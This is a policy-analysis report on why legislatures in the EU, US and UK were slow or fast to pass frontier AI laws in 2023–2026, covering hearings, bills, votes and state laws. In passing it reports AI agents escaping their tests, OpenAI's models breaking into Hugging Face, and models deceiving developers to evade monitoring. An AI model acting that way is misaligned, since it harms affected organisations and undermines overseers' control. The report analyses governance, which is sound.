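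Seven people who had negotiated the Act for Parliament, two of whom had since left Parliament, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. The Spanish minister who had led the talks for the Council also signed the letter. They argued that ranking the risks in this way contradicted the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’*). ANSA quotes them calling the draft "dangerous" and "undemocratic". According to Fortune (2025), they wanted companies to be required to test for risks such as large-scale discrimination and the spread of disinformation.

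Both sides could find support in the Act. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models, which favours the short list, because much weaker systems can also discriminate or spread lies. But the same definition lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk may harm, and a code cannot change the law. The signatories knew what they had meant to agree on, though a court would give more weight to the text than to their account of it.

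The final Code, published that July, partly met their demands. It kept the short list but also required companies to look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. The letter's influence is uncertain, since other critics had made similar complaints. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Benifei and McNamara welcomed the Code as a compromise but had fears about how it would work in practice. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that they said lobbying and geopolitics had put the drafters under considerable pressure. They urged every developer to sign, but Meta refused.

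In this episode, members used expertise and persistence in place of formal powers. Their objections were mostly about harms to rights and democracy. The independent experts had already put loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons on the compulsory list, so members had little reason to fight for their inclusion. The public record contains very little questioning by members of whether the procedures for those risks would work.

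### Seven months for the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission's proposal to lighten the AI Act, went through Parliament about five times as fast as the Act did.

| Stage | AI Act | Days | Digital Omnibus on AI | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 21 April 2021 | | 19 November 2025 | |
| Committee vote | 11 May 2023 (84 to 7) | 750 | 18 March 2026 (101 to 9) | 119 |
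| Parliament's position | 14 June 2023 (499 to 28) | 34 | 26 March 2026 (569 to 45) | 8 |
| Deal with the Council | 8 December 2023 | 177 | 7 May 2026 | 42 |
| Parliament's approval | 13 March 2024 (523 to 46) | 96 | 16 June 2026 (423 to 57) | 40 |
| Total | | 1,057 | | 209 |

Amending a law is easier than writing a new one, so some of the difference was to be expected. Three quarters of it comes from the first stage, when the committees had to agree on who would lead on the AI Act and then deal with thousands of amendments.

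In January 2026 McNamara, one of the two rapporteurs for the omnibus, said he would not act hastily (Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Act Omnibus*). The committees voted nine weeks later. They had a deadline, because strict rules for high-risk AI would start to apply on 2 August and the technical standards that companies needed to comply with them were not ready. If the omnibus became law too late, companies would have to follow the rules without finished standards.

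The Commission had also hurried. Niestadt notes that it did no separate impact assessment, because it considered the changes "technical in nature", and that its call for evidence lasted four weeks. Parliament had asked only two months earlier for impact assessments of all legislative proposals, but it went ahead without one.

The rapporteurs knew the law well. McNamara co-chaired the working group, and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, was a member. According to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026), Kokalari wanted to remove "unnecessary bureaucracy and contradictory rules". But two of the members best placed to oversee the Act's enforcement spent the first half of 2026 rewriting it.

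Most of the debate was about the delay to the high-risk rules and a ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament* highlights both in its account of the committee vote.

The Commission proposed the delay and wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, while Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The final law gives companies until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Business groups welcomed a delay, and some wanted a longer one. Consumer and digital rights groups opposed it.

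The Council and Parliament's committees both added the ban to the Commission's proposal in March, after a public outcry that winter over sexualised pictures of women and children made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The final text bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A year earlier, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), an open letter, had protested that the third draft of the Code made it voluntary for companies to address both harms. Legislators took only a few months to agree on a ban once the harm had visible victims, much as McCubbins and Schwartz's theory of fire alarms predicts.

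The simplification of the EU's AI rules hardly addressed systemic risk and left the duties on it unchanged. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the final text, has nine headings, including registration, personal data, and rules for machinery. Only the one on the AI Office has much to do with the companies that make frontier models. The office gains sole responsibility for overseeing most products that such a company builds on its own model, and the power to inspect them remotely or on site. The Commission must also give it "adequate" staff and money, but no figure is specified.

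Those duties had only just begun to apply, and campaigners who wanted to protect them had good reason not to reopen them in a law meant to cut red tape. But the omnibus was the first chance to amend the Act since 2024, and Parliament approved it about five weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Members now need a new proposal from the Commission to make the Act clearly cover testing before release.

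Support fell from 569 votes in March to 423 in the final vote in June, when 174 members abstained. Some of those who abstained probably disliked the deal the negotiators had reached with the Council, but the totals alone don't show whether they thought it too weak or too strict.

### Superintelligence in questions and debates

The European Parliament seems to have held no hearing devoted to superintelligence in 2026. In March, for instance, members spent plenty of time on AI, but on other subjects. On 10 March they voted for new protections for creative works, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). On 18 March, the day of the committee vote on the omnibus, three committees held a 90-minute hearing on AI and elections, described in the European Parliament's *Democracy and Elections in the AI Era* (2026).

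At a hearing in July, probably of 2025, Christoph Winter of the research organisation LawAI spoke to Parliament's special committee on protecting democracy. He recommended that developers build AI agents to refuse any action that would be illegal for a human in the same position.

The gravest risks came up more often after the Hugging Face break-in. In September Sakis Arnaoutoglou, a Greek socialist, asked the Commission who would apply the brakes if AI began developing the next AI, as iefimerida's *Αρναούτογλου προς Κομισιόν* (2026) reported. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen echoed industry warnings about advanced AI in her annual speech to Parliament that month. The session also covered many other subjects, including emissions trading, defence, the budget, Switzerland and fisheries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

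Parliament held a full debate on the global governance of AI on 22 October. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes wide support for talks with the United States and China, and several comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, wanted a "strategic AI restraint treaty" like those for arms control. Axel Voss, a German conservative who had drafted the special committee's report four years earlier, proposed international inspectors, modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and compulsory tests before a model goes on sale.

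Members agreed much less about Europe's own rules. Kokalari said that Greens and Socialists who wanted more regulation lived on a "different planet", because European developers were already falling behind. Lagodinsky responded by citing the agents that had escaped from their tests. A longer debate would probably not have resolved this policy disagreement.

Several members also wanted the Commission to bring back the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to help people harmed by AI claim compensation. The Commission had withdrawn it in 2025. Benifei has argued that the AI Act leaves a gap because its fines punish companies but don't compensate victims. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner who spoke in the debate, blamed national governments, which had been reluctant to agree to the directive. Members could do little more than complain, because only the Commission can propose the law again.

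According to Uuk, Voss had already told a Politico podcast that the Commission's enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He belongs to the same German party as von der Leyen, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss as party politics. Two other members, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, later joined an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the rules on frontier AI in full, with fines if necessary. The letter also asked the EU to build up its ability to check developers' claims about their models, since the strictest duties depend on companies declaring that they are covered.

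On 12 November Parliament called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, in a non-binding resolution that passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions (The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026)). The resolution was mainly about how EU institutions use AI and how AI affects elections. Parliament had begun work on it in 2025, well before the summer's incidents.

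The resolution also proposed a "European Parliament AI observatory", a unit that would help committees evaluate AI laws after they take effect. That could give the working group some of the support it lacks. But EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) reports that the unit is meant to be budget-neutral, so Parliament would have to staff it with existing employees.

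## Why has Congress held so many AI hearings and passed no frontier AI law?

The European Parliament has to wait for the Commission to propose an AI law, but any member of Congress can propose one. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None of the frontier AI bills had become law by early December, more than three years after senators first questioned the head of OpenAI.

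Only 1 or 2 percent of all bills have become law in recent Congresses. But frontier AI bills had some unusual advantages, including sponsors from both parties and big companies that were "clamoring for regulation", according to Schiff (2026) in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

### Six hearings in the Senate

The best-studied AI hearings are six that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 under the title "Oversight of AI". Leach analysed all six, a total of 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Four covered AI rules in general or insiders' views of their companies, one covered journalism and one covered election deepfakes.

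Leach sorted the testimony by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies serve American values by building it. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his systems could not yet help cure cancer, while Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

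These ideas affected which laws seemed possible. Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers and said he didn't expect a pause in development, although some expert witnesses had called for one. IBM's witness asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which is close to the British government's policy of regulating at the point of use.

Leach, a strong critic of the industry, thinks language models only copy patterns from their training data, and that promises about the future distract legislators from present harms such as discrimination and energy use. She is less interested in whether the hearings examined loss of control. She mentions Blumenthal's belief that superhuman AI might be a couple of years away mainly to point out that he still wouldn't consider slowing AI down.

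Her claim that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry is also too strong. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants in her text, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. The appendix classes eight as purely from the industry, three as combining industry with academic or ethics work, and two as having left the industry. So the industry's share was between 38 and 62 percent, and the higher figure includes William Saunders, who testified as a former OpenAI employee, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the call for a pause.

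It is also unclear who persuaded whom. Leach quotes both Senator Cory Booker and Nvidia's chief scientist saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker said it in the first hearing and the scientist did not testify until the third. Senators may already have held these views, and Leach does not compare these hearings with ones that had fewer industry witnesses.

The senators also kept pursuing regulation. At the first hearing, Altman suggested a federal agency to license the most powerful models. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of such models. Two years later they introduced a bill for compulsory testing run by the Energy Department. By then the industry had changed its position. Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring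 government approval before release would be disastrous.

### Closed forums and a task force

In the autumn of 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held a separate series of nine "AI Insight Forums" with company heads, researchers, unions and campaigners. The press and public could not attend. One forum, on "doomsday scenarios", was probably the Senate's closest equivalent to a hearing on loss of control. The participants' written statements are public, but there is no transcript of the discussion.

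Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call this a consequential mistake. Both work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group that wrote to Schumer in June 2023 to object to off-the-record meetings. In private, a senator can ask a basic question without embarrassment and an executive may answer more frankly, but nobody outside can check what the executive promised. Blumenthal's hearings were open and produced no law either, so secrecy was probably not the main obstacle.

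The forums led to a "roadmap" in May 2024, in which the four senators recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development. They also asked the Senate's committees to write the laws, which is where a bill would have started without the forums.

The House set up a task force in February 2024, with twelve members from each party. Its chairs were Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who studied computer science. Its report that December had 66 findings and 89 recommendations, on subjects from farming to health care. The task force favoured regulating step by step through existing agencies, and its report had little on loss of control.

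Yet the task force probably did more for later legislation than the forums did. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the most ambitious House draft of 2026 to it, and both chairs later sponsored bills about catastrophic harm. Over ten months of meetings, a few members of both parties learned enough to write a bill, though the results took another year and a half to appear.

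### Ten committees, mostly on other subjects

*Hearings*, the unofficial tracker, lists forty committee meetings between March 2025 and May 2026, though several had nothing to do with AI. Ten committees, five in each chamber, held the meetings with AI in the title. The House education committee held six between January and April 2026 in a series called "Building an AI-Ready America". At least four meetings were about China.

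Only one title clearly concerns any of the gravest risks. In December 2025 a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee examined biosecurity "at the Intersection of AI and Biology". No title mentions loss of control or superintelligence, although members sometimes raised these subjects in meetings on other topics.

A House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on 16 April 2026, shortly after Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. According to a press report that Rep. Min's office republished, members began with government data, fake pornography and the use of AI in war. Then Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

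Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill everyone but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would write sensible rules in time. Another Republican asked what a district should do to attract AI firms. Members who hear about existential risk and business opportunities in the same session can leave with a lot to say about AI but without a particular bill to support.

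Congress can concentrate on one AI company when it wants to. In the first week of December 2026, committees in both chambers questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about whether the company's chips had reached China through a firm called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that senators were already discussing subpoenas for Nvidia's board. A suspected breach of the rules and a named executive to blame made this case much easier to pursue than the question of how to contain a model that does not exist yet.

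Ten committees have an interest in AI. Any one of their chairs can call witnesses without the others' agreement, but several of them can hold up the same bill, so it is easier for Congress to hold hearings than to pass a law.

### The fight over state laws

The closest Congress came to passing a law with a large effect on frontier AI was a proposal to stop the states from regulating it. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a huge tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said two weeks later that she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted no, which would have been enough to defeat the bill that day.

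Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority, but its "Byrd rule" excludes provisions with little bearing on the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium to get around this rule. The new version would require states to comply if they wanted money from a federal broadband programme.

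Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, as did child safety groups and musicians worried about imitations of their voices. A late compromise on a five-year moratorium collapsed, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That count overstates the opposition, because supporters of the moratorium, including its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. Nor is the vote evidence that 99 senators wanted to regulate frontier AI, since many were defending laws on deepfakes and children's safety.

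House Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. They gave up in early December. President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill saves time because leaders do not have to schedule a separate debate. It also lets a disputed idea pass with very little scrutiny, which is why opponents of the moratorium fought it so hard. Supporters of federal safety rules could in theory use the same method, but they would need the agreement of the leaders who decide what goes into such bills.

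### From 269 pages to one subject

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft combined rules for frontier developers with provisions on cybersecurity, schools, fraud, whistleblowers and the energy used by data centres. One part would have written CAISI, the federal testing centre, into law. Members had been trying to do that for years. A Senate committee approved such a bill in 2024, but it never reached the floor.

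The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Republicans wanted this in exchange for federal rules, and the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House was unenthusiastic because it had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

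Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would pre-empt state law so broadly. This position is reasonable once a state has passed a serious law of its own, because a company that already has to report incidents to California would have fewer duties if Congress replaced the state's rule with a weaker one.

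FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives an example of what could have been lost. The draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" was broader than the state definitions because it did not require actual harm. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, which are among the best warnings of loss of control a regulator could get.

The sponsors also lacked the formal power to schedule a vote on their draft, though they could attract attention to it. Both sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which would handle much of the bill, but IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that neither had a leadership role there.

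Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier part by itself as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this fast for Congress on any subject. A bill on one subject involves fewer committees, and opponents of the dropped provisions, such as those on schools, no longer have that reason to vote against it.

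According to *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill covered risks of a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. California's law uses the same figures. The sponsors also narrowed the bill's pre-emption of state law. It would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI, according to Policy Gradients, a blog from the Foundation for American Innovation.

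Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Lieu introduced a bipartisan bill the same day that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Another bill, from Representative George Whitesides, would have CAISI monitor how far AI systems are developing their successors. His office describes it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development.

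Members of Congress have proposed giving the main role in regulating frontier AI to the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security or, in the Blumenthal and Hawley bill, the Energy Department. Each choice brings in a different set of committees. The disagreement over which department has the expertise may be sensible, but it makes it harder for supporters of regulation to unite behind one bill.

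Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Saxena mentions one measure that would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits. That description fits FRONTIER, though it isn't clear that FRONTIER was one of the eleven. The House did take up a bill that week on who pays for data centres' power, a cost voters can see on their electricity bills.

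### Nineteen days in the Senate

The Senate's main attempt in 2026 took place in private talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Thune's involvement mattered because he controlled the floor schedule.

The bill they discussed would have given AI developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The senators considered letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking these steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The government could have stopped the release of certain models, subject to a challenge in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state laws.

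Cruz had planned a committee vote before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disagreements over how far to go. One was over who should run the safety tests, with Klobuchar insisting that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

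On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said that the Senate's bipartisan AI safety talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election, so any vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said.

This is partly because Congress ran short of time. Child safety took the committee's slot in July, and the election campaign left few working days in the autumn. But the senators could have used a slot in September if they had agreed on a text, and Thune could have made room on the floor. The senators could not agree on how much power to give the government. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, published her own principles eight days after the talks stalled (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell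 looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026), so Cruz also faced more than one Democratic position.

### The bills in December 2026

On 4 December, Hashim and colleagues compared the three main frontier AI proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have the most advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
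|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Condition for releasing a model | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Meeting safety standards set by the government |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
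| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Stage | Revised text, without Obernolte | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, while the other two bills leave the testing to outside organisations. The Act would also make a developer liable if its model did something unintended to a third party, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think that would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

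Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the main rules would not apply until the middle of 2028. By then the companies may have replaced their models several times.

Obernolte's absence from the new FRONTIER Act suggests that dropping pre-emption lost the bill Republican support. The version he introduced in July had Republican sponsors and would have overridden some state laws, while the revised version protects stronger state laws and has no Republican sponsors. Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking. Not all Republicans insist on pre-emption: Maloy, of Utah, praised the SAFE AI Act for leaving room for her state's own safeguards, in a statement published by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release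 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence permanently would forbid a kind of system instead of testing each model. It would be simpler to state but harder to enforce, because someone would have to decide, before a model existed, whether training it would produce superintelligence. The proposal overlaps somewhat with the mainstream ones, since Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the candidates for Democratic leader in November that the Senate should consider banning AI systems from improving themselves without human control (Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026)).

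Neither Sanders's ban nor the current text of any of the other three seems to have had a hearing or vote. Timing explains some of this. When Hashim and colleagues wrote, the MONITOR Act was a day old and the SAFE AI Act was not yet a bill. All pending bills lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so these were mainly opening positions for that Congress.

Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Hickenlooper expected them to have at most 56 Senate seats, four short of the number needed to end debate on most bills, and the president could still veto what they passed. They will control the committees and the floor, so a lack of time will be a weaker excuse, but they will still need Republican votes.

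### State laws and the White House accord

While Congress negotiated, California, New York and Illinois passed laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three, which rely on published safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. California's has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

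These laws are milder than California's first attempt, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Partly because of the controversy over that bill, state legislators moved away from making developers liable for harm and towards requiring them to publish their safety plans (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company with a poor plan can therefore comply with these laws if it publishes and follows the plan. None of the three laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

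State laws can substitute for a federal one because frontier developers sell everywhere. When OpenAI publishes a safety framework for California regulators, people in Ohio can read it too. State laws also give Congress a reason to act, since companies would rather follow one national rule than a growing number of state ones. But they make agreement harder, because supporters of strict rules could lose the state laws to a weak federal one, and companies gain little from a federal law that leaves the state laws in place.

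The president provided the other substitute, a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AI companies signed it with Trump on 29 September, the day Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks had stalled. Senator Hawley held his hearing on rogue AI the next day. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The task force is due to set minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by the end of January.

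The accord is much faster than any of the bills, and outside audits are among the things the July version of FRONTIER would have required. Similarly, Hashim and colleagues think the licensing system in Schiff's bill would in effect write the administration's current approach to new models into law. A member of Congress who dislikes regulation can reasonably ask what a new law would add.

A law would create a duty that courts could enforce and that would outlast the people who agreed to it. Congress did not vote on the accord, and the next president can drop it. If one of the six companies has no auditor on New Year's Day, the White House can embarrass the company or make it harder for it to win federal contracts, but the accord sets no fine.

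## Is the obstacle time and staff, or unwillingness?

The Senate talks of 2026 stalled partly because the calendar was full and partly because senators could not agree on a text. Most delays to AI legislation have similarly mixed causes. One way to separate them is to work out what each would lead to if it were the main cause, and compare that with the AI laws that did pass quickly.

### Five explanations

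| Explanation | What we should see if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Too little time | Bills that nearly everyone supports still fail, and contested ones do no worse than the rest |
| Too little expertise | Legislatures with more staff pass more AI law, and simple bills pass while technical ones fail |
| Governments that do not want to legislate | The same government moves fast on some AI subjects and not at all on others |
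| Lobbying and fear of losing a race | Bills pass when the industry accepts them and fail when it objects |
| Real disagreement | Members who have studied the subject still split over the risk or the remedy, even when they have time to talk |

The explanations overlap. A lobbyist may persuade a senator that a bill is unworkable, which looks from outside like honest disagreement.

One failed bill is little evidence of unwillingness, because most bills fail. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) includes a scan of 82,967 bills from the six Congresses since 2015. It found 558 with titles about AI, of which 14 became law. That rate of 2.5 percent is slightly above the usual 1 or 2 percent, so Congress does not seem especially hostile to AI bills. But this figure counts minor and major laws equally.

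### The same bill in two Congresses

In October 2023, Elliston Berry, 14, of Texas, and Francesca Mani, 15, of New Jersey, learned that classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. Schools and social media companies did little. *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* (Chow, 2025) reports that Berry's mother contacted the office of Senator Ted Cruz, which drafted the Take It Down Act. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains.

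The Senate passed the bill unanimously in the 2023–24 Congress, but the House never voted on it, as the Senate Commerce Committee records. In December 2024 lawmakers tried to add it to a spending deal, but the deal collapsed after Elon Musk and Donald Trump attacked the package as a whole.

Cruz reintroduced the bill in the new Congress on 16 January 2025, the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 13 February, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks bills. The House had debated it for forty minutes (Congress Docket). Trump signed it on 19 May, 123 days after Cruz reintroduced it.

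The victims, the offence and the Senate's support were the same in both Congresses, but the bill's backing had changed. Cruz had become chair of the Commerce Committee, and his office had persuaded Meta and Snapchat to support the bill. Melania Trump had campaigned for it in Washington, and her husband had told Congress that he looked forward to signing it. A spokesperson for Cruz told Chow that the hardest part of passing such bills is "trying to secure priority and floor time", and credited the First Lady for the House's speed.

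Priority was clearly scarcer than time. The House could have found forty minutes in 2024 if its leaders had wanted to. A bill that nobody blocks takes almost no floor time, while a contested one can take sixty hours in the Senate, so the time a bill needs depends largely on how much people disagree about it.

The bill also avoided a fight with the industry. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a campaign group that supported it, told Chow that companies accepted it partly because it did not change Section 230, the law that protects platforms from being sued over what their users post. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the new rules instead.

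Twelve organisations warned the Senate that the bill could suppress lawful speech, and Democrats on a House committee doubted that a weakened trade commission could enforce it. These objections were serious, but the people who made them could not stop the bill, and few members would have wanted to explain a vote against it.

### Seventy-three days for chatbots

The British case began with the scandal over sexualised images made by Grok. Ofcom, the media regulator, could investigate the social network X but not the stand-alone Grok app in the same way. *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that the Online Safety Act generally covered chatbots only if they searched the internet, produced pornography or let users share content.

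On 15 February 2026 the UK Government announced that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, would close the gap. Ministers tabled a clause on 2 March and added it to the Crime and Policing Bill, which had already been in Parliament for a year.

Baroness Kidron, who had led the revolt over copyright, thought the clause far too weak. In the debate on 18 March, published in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she told peers about Megan Garcia's son Sewell, who had killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to, and whose parents had come to Parliament two weeks earlier. Kidron wanted new criminal offences, while the government wanted a power to write the rules later. One of her offences would have carried up to five years in prison for supplying a chatbot that produced tactics for terrorists, or one that nobody had assessed for that risk.

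| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 February | The government announces the new power |
| 2 March | Ministers table the clause |
| 18 March | Peers back Kidron's offence by 203 to 148 and the government's clause by 83 to 64 |
| 16 April | Peers decline, by 121 to 115, to insist on Kidron's amendments after MPs had rejected them |
| 29 April | The bill becomes law |

LBC's de Wolfe reported the vote on Kidron's offence, and UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) lists how peers voted on the clause. Kidron herself voted against it.

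Time was short by the end. On 16 April, according to Parallel Parliament, Kidron's supporters gave up their speeches "in the interest of time" and she cut her own so that the House could get to the vote. The shortage of time limited what peers could say about the law but did not stop it from passing.

The speed is also a little misleading, because Parliament passed a power and not a set of duties. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers bring AI services under the Online Safety Act, but only to deal with illegal content and the serious crimes listed in that Act. The *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explained that leaving the details to regulations would let the government consult fully on new risks. Ministers must report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026.

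A consultation on how to use the power opened on 8 December and runs for seven weeks, with regulations to follow in 2027 (UK Government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026)). The law took 73 days from the announcement, but at least a year will have passed before chatbot companies face any new duty under it. Kidron had complained in April of "process, not action".

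Terrorism is among the listed crimes, so regulations made under the power could cover one of the gravest risks, a chatbot that helps someone plan an attack with a biological weapon. They would be much harder to apply to a model that escapes during its developer's own tests, because the power concerns internet services and their users.

### What loss of control lacks

| | Take It Down Act | Chatbot power | A law on loss of control |
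|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Teenagers who testified | Children and bereaved parents | So far mainly companies, such as Hugging Face |
| Offence | Publishing an image | Content and conduct that are already illegal | None agreed; nobody may have intended an escape |
| Sponsor | A committee chair, then the president and First Lady | The prime minister | Britain: no minister. Congress: senators who could not agree |
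| Opponents | Civil liberties groups | Peers who wanted stricter rules | Some developers, and both parties over state laws |

Victims matter because they get a subject noticed. When Berry's mother contacted a senator, she raised the kind of alarm that McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators prefer to answer. But victims are not enough to get a law passed, since the Take It Down Act had the same victims when it failed in 2024. Writers and musicians also had a clear grievance over copyright, and they lost because the government opposed them.

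Kidron led the British campaigns on copyright and chatbots. The Lords backed her on both, and the Commons, where the government has a majority, overruled them each time. Government sponsorship seems close to a requirement for such measures in Britain, and victims make a government more likely to offer it.

A clear offence also keeps the debate short, because everyone can tell whether someone has published a fake nude. To write a law on loss of control, legislators have to decide what a careful developer would have done, who checks, and whether the rule applies before a model has any customers. Opponents can dispute each of these decisions, and some of their arguments will be good.

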